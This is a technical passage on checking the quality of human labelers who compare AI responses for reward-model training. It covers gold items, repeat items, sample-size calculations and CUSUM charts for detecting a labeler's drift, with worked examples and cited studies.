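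A reward model trained on other people's labels is less likely to share the current labelers' faults, though it will have its own. Zhang's team also built reward models that predict a spread of opinion for each response instead of a single score. These were better at distinguishing pairs that divide people from pairs on which people agree, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A developer could use such a model to look for pairs with a clear winner and little predicted disagreement.

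Potato is stricter about turning ordinary items into gold. It doesn't count answers from automated raters, because programs that rely on the same reference data can make the same mistakes. If it did, a few programs could add a shared error to the answer key before any person had looked at the item.

### The mix of correct answers

Gold items also need to be checked as a set, because labelers can exploit a pattern across them. If the longer response is correct in 80% of gold items, someone who always picks the longer one will score 80%. Randomizing left-right order stops people from passing by always clicking on the same side, but not by always picking the longer response.

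The idea comes from early work on crowdsourcing. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked 255 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether products matched a search. "Not Matching" was correct for 82.67% of the test results. The team gave five groups of workers different sets of gold items, in which the share of "Not Matching" answers ranged from 8% to 84%. Workers had to pass 20 gold items at the start and then got five more for every 20 results they saw. When they made a mistake, they saw the correct answer and why it was correct.

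| "Not Matching" among gold items | Average accuracy of individual workers |
|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 79.0% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the gold items had about the same mix of answers as the test, but even then they scored below the 82.67% they would have got by answering "Not Matching" every time. The majority vote of several workers was most accurate when the gold answers were most balanced, at 87.67%, compared with 85% for the 84% set. Le and colleagues think workers learned which answer to expect and then missed the exceptions.

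This seems to conflict with Liu's advice that gold items should follow the same distribution as normal work. The conflict may be partly because Le's workers saw the correct answers and so learned from the gold items what to expect. Workers would learn much less from gold items without feedback. Le's groups were also small, with 17 to 37 people in each passing the initial test, and the experiment ran once. Balance still helps to catch shortcuts, so a developer can keep the prompts and response styles typical but make the longer response the correct choice about half the time.

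Ziegler and colleagues had a related problem when they asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. If most scores were 7 or 8, labelers could pass the quality filter with a simple strategy.

### How gold items wear out

A good gold item can become useless during a long campaign if it no longer resembles the other comparisons. Ziegler's gold items became easier to spot as training changed the model's writing, and developers who collect comparisons from successive models face the same problem. For example, if newer models use more headings, a gold item without any may stand out.

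Old gold items can also become too easy. As models improve, obvious mistakes get rarer in normal work, but the gold items still contain the mistakes of an early model. A labeler may then keep a perfect score on the gold items while struggling with current comparisons.

Repeating gold items is another problem, because people remember them. Le's team had often run similar tasks on Mechanical Turk, and "Matching" had been the right answer about 80% of the time. Because returning workers can learn the gold items, the team made "Not Matching" the usual answer in this experiment and used gold items that were new to crowdsourcing platforms. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also warns that workers notice and flag repeated gold questions when the pool is small. If one in twenty of Ines's 400 weekly comparisons is gold, she will use up a pool of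 100 in five weeks and a pool of 30 in a week and a half. Labelers who share a chat room can also tell each other about items that keep coming up.

Gold answers can go out of date when the labeling instructions change, as the instructions did during the InstructGPT project. An answer chosen for helpfulness may be wrong once the developer puts truthfulness first. Fixed ratings can also go out of date when labelers' standards shift. In Ziegler's project, scores on the 1-to-10 scale drifted because labelers adjusted to the changing model, so an equally careful labeler might later give a 5 to a response that once deserved a 7. Choices between two responses are less prone to this drift because the labeler sees both.

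There is no established schedule for replacing gold items. A sensible minimum is to add new ones whenever the developer changes the model or the instructions, and to retire items before a labeler sees them twice. In a campaign with weekly batches, some candidate gold items can come from each new batch so that they look like the other comparisons in it.

New items, however, make scores harder to compare over time. If Ines's score falls the week the gold items change, she may have become careless or the new items may be harder. Keeping some old items for a while helps separate the two explanations, provided she hasn't seen them before. Potato similarly reports scores on the developer's original gold items separately, because everyone is tested from the same original pool, while the number of later additions a labeler sees depends on when they joined.

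### Where new gold items come from

Experts can write gold items by hand, but this is slow and expensive. Oleson and colleagues proposed an alternative called programmatic gold in 2011. According to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, their method generates new gold items from correct answers that workers have already given. People inspect samples of the work to see what mistakes workers make. The developer then introduces the same mistakes into correct items, so the right answer to each altered item is already known.

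Planting errors could work well for preference data. If spot checks show that labelers overlook wrong dates, a developer can take a correct response from the current model, change one date, and pair the altered response with another correct response of similar quality. The item has a clear answer and looks like current data. But it only tests for mistakes that somebody thought to plant, and labelers may learn to hunt for wrong dates if too many gold items contain them.

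Another option is to turn ordinary comparisons into gold when labelers agree on them. Potato can do this once three people have given the same answer. For preference data, three is too few. Suppose a quarter of comparisons are clear, with 95% of people choosing the same response, and the rest are close calls that split people 60 to 40. Three people will all agree on 86% of the clear comparisons and 28% of the close calls. Since close calls are three times as common, they will make up about half of the new gold items. If five people must agree, close calls will still make up about a quarter.

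Abraham and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of handmade gold items and sending new candidates to the more reliable workers. Their system keeps collecting answers to a question until one is clearly ahead, which saves money when the question has a correct answer. But a preference comparison that needs many votes to settle is probably a close call, and a developer should leave it out of the gold set.

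A developer can also reuse trusted people's work as gold items. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a system at the health technology company Qure.ai for checking people who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 recordings contains three that doctors, administrators or a senior colleague have already processed, so the supply of gold items grows as the trusted staff work. The system saves a copy of the trusted answer when it assigns a recording and scores the person against that copy, so the score doesn't change if a doctor later corrects the answer. Preference campaigns need a similar record of the answer and instructions in force when each item was assigned, or a change in the guidelines could make a labeler's earlier work look wrong.

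## How many checked items does it take to judge one labeler?

Suppose Ines gets 20 gold items in a week and misses three. If careful people choose the fixed answer 95% of the time, a labeler who never lapses should miss about one. But such a labeler will still miss three or more by chance in about 8% of weeks. A labeler who flips a coin on one comparison in five will miss two or fewer in 45% of weeks. One week of gold items is therefore too little evidence to tell these two labelers apart.

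*How Humans Help LLMs* works out how much evidence is enough to judge one labeler. It uses the same attentiveness model as the research on gold items, where η is the share of comparisons a labeler judges with care. The developer has to infer η from how often the labeler's choices match a second judgment.

### Agreement with an expert

Suppose an expert judges a sample of Ines's comparisons without seeing her choices. For one comparison, let p be the probability that Ines picks the first response when she judges with care, and pₑ the probability that the expert picks it. They agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second, which has probability

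p × pₑ + (1 − p)(1 − pₑ) = (1 + c) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½).

When Ines flips a coin, she matches the expert half the time. If c̄ is the average of c over all the comparisons, the overall probability of agreement is

η(1 + c̄)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + c̄η) / 2.

The quantity c̄ describes how clear the comparisons are to both people. It is 1 if both are always certain and always agree, close to 0 if either sees mostly toss-ups, and negative if they tend to lean in opposite directions. If Ines and the expert would each pick the short answer about necklaces 73% of the time, c is 0.21 for that comparison, and they would agree 61% of the time even when both are careful.

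On a gold item, the fixed answer takes the place of a completely certain expert. If careful people choose that answer 95% of the time, c is 0.9.

For ordinary comparisons, 0.5 is a realistic value of c̄. It means two careful people agree 75% of the time, which is close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers and the 73% to 77% between researchers and labelers in Stiennon's project.

A developer can calculate only the product of c̄ and η from an agreement rate, not their separate values. Suppose Ines agrees with the expert 70% of the time. She may be careful on four comparisons in five (η = 0.8) with c̄ at 0.5, or she may be careful every time with c̄ at 0.4 because her taste is a little further from the expert's. More checks will measure her agreement rate more precisely, but they can't distinguish these two explanations. A simple cutoff on the agreement rate is provably the best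 test that uses only agreement, but the proof assumes that the developer knows c̄. A developer can estimate c̄ by giving the same comparisons to trusted labelers, but that measures how clear the comparisons are to them, not to Ines.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to tell a labeler who is always careful (η = 1) from one who is careful 80% of the time (η = 0.8), and accepts a 5% chance of failing a labeler who is always careful and a 5% chance of passing one who lapses.

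On clear gold items (c̄ = 0.9), the two labelers should score 95% and 86%. Their actual scores on n items will scatter around these rates with a standard deviation of √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). In a normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, and another 5% fall that far above it. The cutoff therefore has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 95% and 1.645 above 86%, which requires

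n = [1.645 × (√(0.95 × 0.05) + √(0.86 × 0.14)) / (0.95 − 0.86)]² ≈ 107.

The developer would flag anyone who misses ten or more of the 107 items. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that the normal approximation can be poor for rates close to 0% or 100%. It works well enough here, since an exact calculation gives a 4.2% chance of flagging the careful labeler and a 5.7% chance of failing to flag the lapsing one.

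The same formula gives the number of checks for other labelers and other material:

| Labeler to tell apart from an always careful one | Clear gold items (c̄ = 0.9) | Ordinary comparisons (c̄ = 0.5) | Close calls (c̄ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing (η = 0) | 7 | 38 | 265 |
| Careful half the time (η = 0.5) | 24 | 146 | 1,060 |
| Careful four times in five (η = 0.8) | 107 | 860 | 6,500 |
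| Careful nine times in ten (η = 0.9) | 350 | 3,350 | 26,000 |

The number of checks needed rises steeply because it roughly quadruples each time the gap between two expected scores halves. For the labeler with an η of 0.8, the gap is 9 points on clear gold items but only 2 points on close calls.

If one comparison in twenty is a gold item, Ines must judge about 2,140 comparisons to answer 107 gold items. At 400 comparisons a week, that takes more than five weeks. In a six-week contract like the one Lambert describes, the developer would get the result during the last batch. Doubling the share of gold items would halve the wait, but a tenth of the work the developer pays for would then be tests.

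Someone who only guesses is much easier to catch. Seven gold items are enough, and Ines would see that many in about two working days. If lapses are random, the ones that take longest to detect also do the least damage. In the necklace example, an η of 0.8 left the ranking of the two responses unchanged.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within the same theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings. This inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate clusters of good and bad labelers. Many labelers in a campaign may therefore fall between the two values in the test. Someone with an η of 0.9 would miss ten or more of the 107 gold items 57% of the time, so the verdict on that person would be close to chance.

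### Why weekly expert checks are impractical

The calculation for ordinary comparisons assumes a reviewer who only counts agreements. *How Humans Help LLMs* also asks how well any test could do, even one that used the true probability that people prefer each response. For any such test, the two error rates must add up to at least

½ × e^(−nD),

where n is the number of checked comparisons and D measures how different the choices of the two labelers look. On close calls, careful choices look much like coin flips, so D is tiny and the errors fall slowly.

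The researchers calculated this lower bound for four preference datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reducing the combined error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked comparisons. Skywork took far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear.

These figures are a rough guide, because the researchers had to estimate how strongly people prefer each response. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they used reward models and adjusted the models' probabilities to fit the recorded labels. They used GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback and people's ratings only for HelpSteer.

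The paper's example is a labeler who judges 1,000 comparisons a week. Reaching a verdict every week would mean checking a few hundred of them, which the researchers call infeasible. A company that could pay experts to check that many could have them do the labeling instead, and someone would still have to check the experts. For Ines, 100 checks would cover a quarter of her week's work, and 500 would be more than she labels in a week.

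This is a strong argument against using expert checks to catch small lapses every week, but spot checks are still useful. If c̄ is 0.5, an expert needs to judge only about 38 comparisons to recognize someone who guesses all the time. Experts can also save effort by concentrating on clear cases. Suppose half of Ines's comparisons have a c of 0.9 and the other half a c of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. A reviewer who could pick out the clear half in advance would need to judge about 107 comparisons instead of 860.

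The formula also counts defensible and hasty disagreements alike. A reviewer who asks whether a careful person could have made the labeler's choice learns more from each check, although that judgment is subjective.

### Stopping the test early

A developer can also save checks by not fixing their number in advance. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues study experts who mark finished labels as right or wrong, an approach that suits gold items better than items that depend on taste. Measuring an error rate precisely takes many checks. If 10% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, checking 100 of them gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and checking 200 reduces it only to about 3.75.

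The team recommends acceptance sampling, a factory inspection method used only to decide whether to accept or reject a batch. In the sequential version, the inspector updates the decision after every item and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

In simulations with existing datasets, the sequential plan saved more checks when the error rate was clearly acceptable or unacceptable. An error rate of 1% counted as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. In CoNLL 2003, a dataset for recognizing names, 6.4% of sentences contained errors, and the sequential plan stopped after 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a fixed plan. In IMDB, the error rate was 2.0%, between the two limits, and the sequential plan took 462 checks, compared with 682 for the fixed plan.

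The same idea works for Ines's gold items. To choose between an η of 1 and an η of 0.8, the developer can keep a running score that rises by 1.03 for each miss and falls by 0.10 for each correct answer. Each change is the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability for the lapsing labeler and its probability for the careful one. The developer flags Ines if the score reaches 2.94 and clears her if it reaches −2.94. Thirty correct answers in a row would clear her, and three misses at the start would flag her. On average, the test would end after roughly 50 or 60 gold items instead of 107.

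That still means about three weeks of work for Ines, and the score assumes that her η stays the same throughout. Restarting the test every few weeks would pick up later changes, but each restart would also give a careful labeler another chance to fail.

### Asking the same person twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes showing a labeler some items twice and counting how often the two choices match, instead of comparing the labeler's choices with an expert's. This avoids penalizing labelers for having unusual tastes.

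If the labeler flips a coin, the choices match half the time. A careful labeler may also change their mind, and the model gives this a probability of δ/2. The overall probability of a match is then

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

This is the formula for expert checks with 1 − δ in place of c̄. If δ is 0.1, a careful labeler repeats 95% of their choices and one with an η of 0.8 repeats 86%. These are the same rates as for the clear gold items, so the developer again needs about 107 checks. The developer needs fewer repeat items than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. The researchers expect this to be common because careful people should be consistent with themselves.

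The formula may underestimate how well repeats work, because it treats a pair of judgments as either careful or random. If lapses occur independently on the two occasions, the labeler has to be careful both times, so η² replaces η. With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the match rate then falls to 79%, and about 41 repeats would be enough.

### How consistent careful people are

The number of checked items needed depends heavily on δ, which the researchers assume is small, using 0.02 in several simulations. Two studies of moral choices suggest that δ varies a great deal with the material. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone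 agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs.

Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). That corresponds to a δ of about 0.48, and a developer would need nearly 800 repeats to tell such a person from one with an η of 0.8. Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, because Boerstler's team excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar results with 404 participants who had passed all their attention checks. On average, these participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more tradeoffs.

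People can be inconsistent when they choose between chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

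If all ten participants were fully careful, 68% implies a δ of 0.64, and the test would take roughly 1,900 repeats. The sample is far too small to establish a general value, and some participants may have been careless. Some changes may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that δ is 0.1 or less.

Close calls are a problem for repeat items too, because careful people contradict themselves more often on close calls. A developer can repeat only clear comparisons, or compare Ines's consistency with that of other labelers who saw the same repeats. The first option again requires someone to know which comparisons are clear, and the second brings back some of the differences in taste that repeats are meant to avoid.

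### Memory and consistent shortcuts

A labeler who remembers their first answer can repeat it without judging the comparison again. Suppose a labeler has an η of 0.8 and δ is 0.1, so 86% of their repeat choices should match their first answers. If they recognize half of the repeats and copy their earlier answers, the match rate rises to 93%, close to the 95% the developer expects from a careful labeler.

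It's unclear how often labelers remember repeated items. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that labelers didn't notice swaps in their recorded preferences, which suggests that people remember their choices poorly. But a labeler who misses a swap may still recognize a strange prompt when it comes back.

Waiting longer before repeating a pair should help, and so should changing how it looks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were, then repeated pairs after a substantial delay and in reverse order. In a preference campaign, reversing the order also exposes a labeler who always clicks on the left, because they would pick a different response each time the pair was reversed. If the order stayed the same, they would look perfectly consistent.

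Repeating an item with the responses in reverse order doesn't catch a labeler who always picks the longer one. That labeler will match their earlier choice every time and score higher than an honest labeler who sometimes reconsiders. The attentiveness model doesn't account for this because it treats all carelessness as random guessing. A long campaign therefore needs both repeat items, which don't penalize unusual tastes, and gold items balanced for length, which can reveal a consistent shortcut.

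*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests a way to test consistency without showing the same pair twice. If Ines prefers response A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. She is less likely to answer from memory than on a repeat, and all three choices are new data. But each test is weaker than a repeat, because a labeler who flips coins will contradict herself in only a quarter of such triples, compared with half of all repeats. A labeler who always chooses the longest response will pass both tests. The paper sets out the theory and leaves a full evaluation to later work.

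### The square-root rule

An older result seems to allow far fewer gold items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many gold items, or questions with known answers, a developer should include when each worker can answer only a limited number of questions. More gold items help the developer judge each worker, but leave room for fewer questions whose answers the developer wants.

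The researchers studied numerical estimates, such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker guesses too high or too low by a constant amount, plus random noise. If a worker answers ℓ questions and k of them have known answers, the error of the pooled estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

The best number of gold items is about the square root of the number of comparisons a labeler does. For Ines's 400 weekly comparisons, that is 20 gold items, the same 5% as in the example. If workers also differ in how noisy their guesses are, the best number rises to about 32.

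The developer can use far fewer questions with known answers by also comparing each worker's other answers with those of their colleagues. The number needed per worker is then about ℓ, the number of questions the worker answers, divided by the square root of the total number of questions. With 10,000 questions in all, someone who answers 400 would need only about four with known answers. But this method depends heavily on a correct model of the workers. In a simulation where the model ignored workers' individual biases, the method needed known answers for almost half of the questions and still did worse than the simpler method.

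The team tested the rule on 155 students' guesses at the prices of household goods and on 386 people's predictions for American football games. The rule fitted the football data well, but for the prices, the best number of known questions was somewhat larger than it predicted.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* repeats the square-root rule as general advice, but Liu, Steyvers and Ihler wanted accurate pooled answers, whereas the 107-item calculation is for judging one worker fairly. When answers are pooled, the other workers' answers limit the damage if the developer slightly misjudges one worker. They can't do that when the developer is deciding whether to remove Ines, or when each comparison gets only one label.

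A few checks can be reasonable if the developer only wants to weight each labeler's answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from robots, repeated the same 20 scenarios for every participant and gave more weight to consistent people when combining their answers. Its measure covers several possible actions in each scenario, so it provides more information than 20 single choices. With only 20 repeated comparisons, a labeler whose true rate of matching their earlier answers is 90% could easily score anywhere from 75% to 100%.

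## How can lasting drift be told from a bad week?

Suppose a developer tests every labeler every week, and the test wrongly flags 5% of those whose work is sound. The probability that a sound labeler will go 20 weeks without a flag is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of sound labelers will get at least one. With 100 sound labelers, the developer would have about five false flags to investigate every week.

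A simple rule for Ines would do even worse. If three or more misses among her 20 weekly gold items raise a flag, a careful labeler who gets 95% right has about an 8% chance of being flagged in any one week and a 79% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 weeks. Raising the threshold to five misses cuts the 20-week chance to 5%, but a labeler whose accuracy has fallen to 80% would then be flagged in only 37% of weeks. The stricter rule also treats each week separately, so someone who misses four items in each of three consecutive weeks gets no flag, although a careful labeler has only about a four-in-a-million chance of doing that badly.

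### Rolling averages

Combining several weeks of results makes it easier to tell drift from a bad week, but combining the whole campaign delays detection. If Ines has answered 300 gold items at 95% accuracy and then drops to 80%, her overall accuracy takes another 150 gold items, or seven and a half weeks, to fall to 90%.

A rolling average covers only the most recent items. Ines's expected score over the last 60 items would fall to 90% after one week at the new level and 80% after three. Chance typically moves a careful labeler's 60-item average by about 3 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a single week's 20 items. A longer window reduces this variation but takes longer to show a decline, and the developer must choose the length without knowing how quickly labelers will decline. One unlucky week stays in a three-week window for three weeks, so it can cause three flags in a row.

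### The cumulative-sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954 that needs no window. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adapts the running score from the sequential test so that it can continue for the whole campaign. For a fall in gold accuracy from 95% to 80%, the steps are:

- a correct answer adds ln(0.80 / 0.95) = −0.17
- a wrong answer adds ln(0.20 / 0.05) = +1.39
- if the sum would drop below zero, it stays at zero
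- if it reaches 4, the developer flags the labeler.

Suppose Ines's sum is at zero when she misses an item, which takes it to 1.4. Five correct answers bring it down to about 0.5. Two misses raise it to 3.3, two correct answers lower it to 3.0, and another miss, her fourth in 11 items, takes it past 4. Three misses in a row would also have taken it past 4.

The floor at zero prevents a labeler's earlier good work from offsetting later errors. Without it, 300 gold items at 95% accuracy would put Ines's sum at about −28, and if her accuracy then dropped to 80%, the sum would take about 200 more items to return to zero.

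At 80% accuracy, the sum rises by an average of 0.14 per gold item (0.8 × −0.17 + 0.2 × 1.39). Dividing 4 by 0.14 gives an average detection time of roughly 29 gold items. If one comparison in twenty is gold, that is about 570 comparisons, or a week and a half of Ines's work. The division ignores the floor and overshoot (the last miss usually carries the sum past 4). These two errors nearly cancel here, and an exact calculation gives about 27 items.

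A higher threshold means fewer false flags and a longer wait:

| Threshold | Gold items to detect a fall to 80% | Comparisons, at 5% gold | Gold items between false flags | Careful labelers flagged within 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 570 | about 1,000 | about a third |
| 6 | 43 | 860 | about 7,500 | about 5% |
| 8 | 57 | 1,140 | more than 50,000 | less than 1% |

A flag at a threshold of 4 is therefore not enough by itself to justify removing a labeler. A threshold of 6 has the same false-flag rate as the weekly five-miss rule and modestly shortens the average wait, from nearly three weeks to about two.

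The chart is slower to catch smaller declines. With these steps, the sum tends to rise only if accuracy is below about 89%. A labeler who judges four in five comparisons carefully scores 86% on clear gold items and would reach a threshold of 4 after about 50 of them. One whose accuracy slips to 90% reaches it mostly by chance, after about 120. A developer who wants to catch such small lapses can choose steps suited to a smaller fall in accuracy, but will need many more gold items.

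### Checking whether the decline lasts

CUSUM detects a change but doesn't show whether it will last. If Ines is ill and gets only 60% of her gold items right for a week, her sum will probably pass 4, even though she may be back to normal by the following Monday.

To tell lasting drift from a bad week, the developer can give the flagged labeler new gold items. Suppose she gets 30, and four or more misses confirm the drift. A careful labeler fails this second test 6% of the time, and someone still at 80% accuracy fails it 88% of the time. With a flagging threshold of 4, adding the second test cuts the share of careful labelers wrongly confirmed as drifting within 20 weeks from about a third to about 2%. If the developer temporarily doubles her share of gold items to one in ten, the test takes 300 comparisons, which is less than a week's work. The items must be new because counting the misses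 that caused the flag again would bias the result toward confirming it.

A temporary decline can have causes outside the labeler. *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* (Yin and Chen) distinguishes internal causes of changing quality, such as learning and boredom, from external ones, such as bonuses. A developer should record changes in pay next to the gold scores. If many labelers decline in the week a bonus ends, their charts will look like many separate cases of drift.

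### Models of changing accuracy

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter to estimate each labeler's accuracy over time instead of waiting for a flag. The filter keeps many weighted guesses about the labeler's current accuracy. After each answer, the guesses that fit it best gain weight, and small random changes to the guesses allow for the possibility that the labeler has changed. The program then uses the estimates to choose whom to ask next.

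Their method infers the correct answers from the labelers' own answers, so it needs no gold items. This saves money but would be risky in a preference campaign, since many comparisons have no correct answer and a shift shared by the whole pool would also shift the inferred answers. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) describes a related approach that can track labelers with short records and gaps, which is useful when each comparison goes to only a few labelers.

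*Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) illustrates why the order of errors matters. Two workers, Alice and Bob, each get five of ten answers right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob starts badly but gets the last four right, so Bob looks like the better choice for the next task.

The model gives each worker a hidden score x that changes from one answer to the next:

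x = c + φ × (previous x) + random noise,

and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The constant c pushes the score up or down, and φ sets how much of the previous score carries over. If φ is between −1 and 1, the score keeps returning to a long-run level of c / (1 − φ).

That assumption determines whether the model predicts that a worker will recover from a fall in accuracy. With c = 0.3 and φ = 0.9, long-run accuracy is 95%. If a bad day lowers the worker's accuracy to 80% and no further shocks occur, the model predicts a recovery to 94% within 20 answers. According to Jung's team, Donmez and colleagues assumed that each score equals the previous one plus noise (c = 0 and φ = 1). Under that assumption, the best forecast after a fall to 80% is that accuracy stays at 80%. Because each model assumes in advance whether falls are temporary or lasting, neither can distinguish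 drift from a bad week unless the developer has enough data to estimate φ.

Jung and colleagues tested their model on workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, giving 163 answers each on average. After learning from a worker's first ten answers, the model predicted whether each later answer would be correct. It did better than predictions based on the worker's accuracy to date for all but seven workers, on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. Skipping uncertain cases raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 82% but did not improve the simpler method.

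This is good evidence that errors come in patterns, but the researchers had the correct answer to every question. For Ines, a developer has the correct answer to only one comparison in twenty, so the model would learn about her much more slowly. Jung and Lease, in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, studied two ways to work with few gold labels, which were using them all for initial training and updating the model periodically. Periodic updating is safer for a long campaign, because gold labels from the first week contain no information about a decline in the fifth.

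### When to show the next gold item

If gold items are a fixed 5% of the work, a labeler is tested as often after three misses in a day as after a perfect month. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) instead uses a program that chooses at each step whether to give a worker a test question, give them real work or dismiss them. In its model, a worker is either skilled or unskilled, and starts out diligent but may lapse into guessing after any question. The worker's state is hidden, so the program keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every test.

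The developer's accuracy target sets the penalty for an error. For a target of 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. On average, a skilled worker with 90% accuracy earns 0.6 points per question, and one who guesses between two options loses one point. Ignoring the cost of the questions, the worker's answers are worth collecting as long as the chance that the worker has lapsed into guessing is below 37.5%.

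Suppose this skilled worker has a 1% chance of lapsing after each question and has answered six since the probability of a lapse was last near zero. That probability is then about 6%. A correct answer to a gold item lowers it to 3%, while a wrong one raises it to 24%. A second wrong answer raises it to about 61%, well above the level at which the work is worth having. One miss is therefore a reason to test again immediately, and two in a row can be a reason to stop.

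In simulations with these accuracies and this lapse rate, the program learned a similar routine. It tested new workers at the start, then made about one question in six a gold item, and tested more after a wrong answer. Ines gets less testing than that. The simulated workers needed more because, with a 1% chance of lapsing on each question, they stopped trying after about 100 questions on average. With no risk of lapses, all the testing should come at the start. Ines does 400 comparisons a week for weeks, so her lapse rate is probably much lower, and the best share of gold items would be lower too.

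Bragg and colleagues also replayed answers from real workers who matched names in sentences to Wikipedia pages. On one of three datasets, the program earned 111% more points than a policy that tested people only at the start. The accuracy of the collected answers rose from 87.5% to 90.8%, though the program collected fewer answers. These data had no timestamps, so the researchers shuffled each worker's answers and set the lapse rate to zero. The gain came from finding poor workers, so the only evidence that adaptive testing catches drift comes from the simulations.

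The simulated workers also never recovered from a lapse, so the model doesn't cover temporary declines like a bad week. The researchers say gold questions suit only work with objective answers. A developer collecting preference data could use the method to schedule gold items with clear answers, but would still need another way to track labelers' judgment on close calls.

### Three reasons for a falling agreement rate

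If a labeler's accuracy falls on gold items with near-certain answers, the labeler is probably the cause. Agreement on ordinary comparisons is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how clear the comparisons are. Ines's agreement with two colleagues fell from 74% to 61% in week five. She may have gone from always careful to careful less than half the time, or she may have worked as carefully as before while the comparisons became less than half as clear.

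Chance could also explain the drop. Only about 40 of her comparisons that week went to all three people, and a drop of 13 points is about twice the change that chance typically produces in a sample that small. In a pool of 100 steady labelers, two or three would show a drop that large in any given week.

A real fall can have three causes. Ines may have become careless or adopted a new standard. The comparisons may have become harder, because an improved model makes fewer obvious mistakes and its answers differ less. Ziegler and colleagues note that similar outputs often have no clear winner, and such pairs made up a large part of their training data because the texts came from the same model. Finally, the standard behind the reference labels may have changed, because the developer revised the guidelines or the people who supply those labels began to judge differently.

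Repeat items, results from the rest of the pool, and anchor items help separate these causes. Anchor items are gold items that stay the same, with the same answers, throughout the campaign.

| What changed | Ines's score on anchor items | Her repeats of older comparisons | The rest of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines became careless | Falls | More reversals, in both directions | Steady |
| Ines's standard changed | Falls on the kind of item concerned | Reversals mostly in one direction | Steady |
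| The comparisons got harder | Steady | Steady | Agreement falls on new comparisons |
| The guidelines changed | Falls if the answer key is out of date | Reversals in the direction of the new rule | Same shift, from the same date |
| The reference labelers drifted | Steady | Steady | Agreement with the reference falls, agreement with one another is steady |

Ines's two colleagues agreed with each other as often as before, which suggests that the comparisons had not become harder. If the whole pool's agreement had fallen by 10 points, there would be little reason to single her out for a 13-point drop. The pool's average should be calculated only from labelers who worked in both periods, because it also changes when people join or leave.

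Comparing a labeler with the rest of the pool doesn't reveal drift when everyone drifts together, as Ziegler's labelers did when rating texts from 1 to 10. Even two good labelers often used that scale differently, so the researchers had to convert the scores before comparing them. If everyone gets stricter as the model improves, the average rating can stay at 7 while the texts get much better. Asking labelers to rate some early texts again would show that their standards had changed.

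To avoid showing anyone the same anchor twice, a developer could prepare 200 before the campaign, divide them at random into ten sets of 20, and give each labeler a different set every two weeks. If labelers get the sets in different orders, an unusually hard set won't make the whole pool seem to decline at once. Anchors from an old model may start to stand out, so a steady score on them is weaker evidence late in a campaign, while repeats of recent comparisons are harder to spot.

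### Repeats have to span the change

The hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* show how an audit can miss a change. Two labelers marked uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, the researchers later showed each labeler 40 items from early in their order again, under new identifiers. One labeler gave the same answer to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67.

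The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. The first labeler changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like ordinary indecision. This labeler felt they were growing more annoyed as the work went on, but their rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat after the first fifth of the items. They may have been partly right, because their rate was higher in a separate set of items labeled later.

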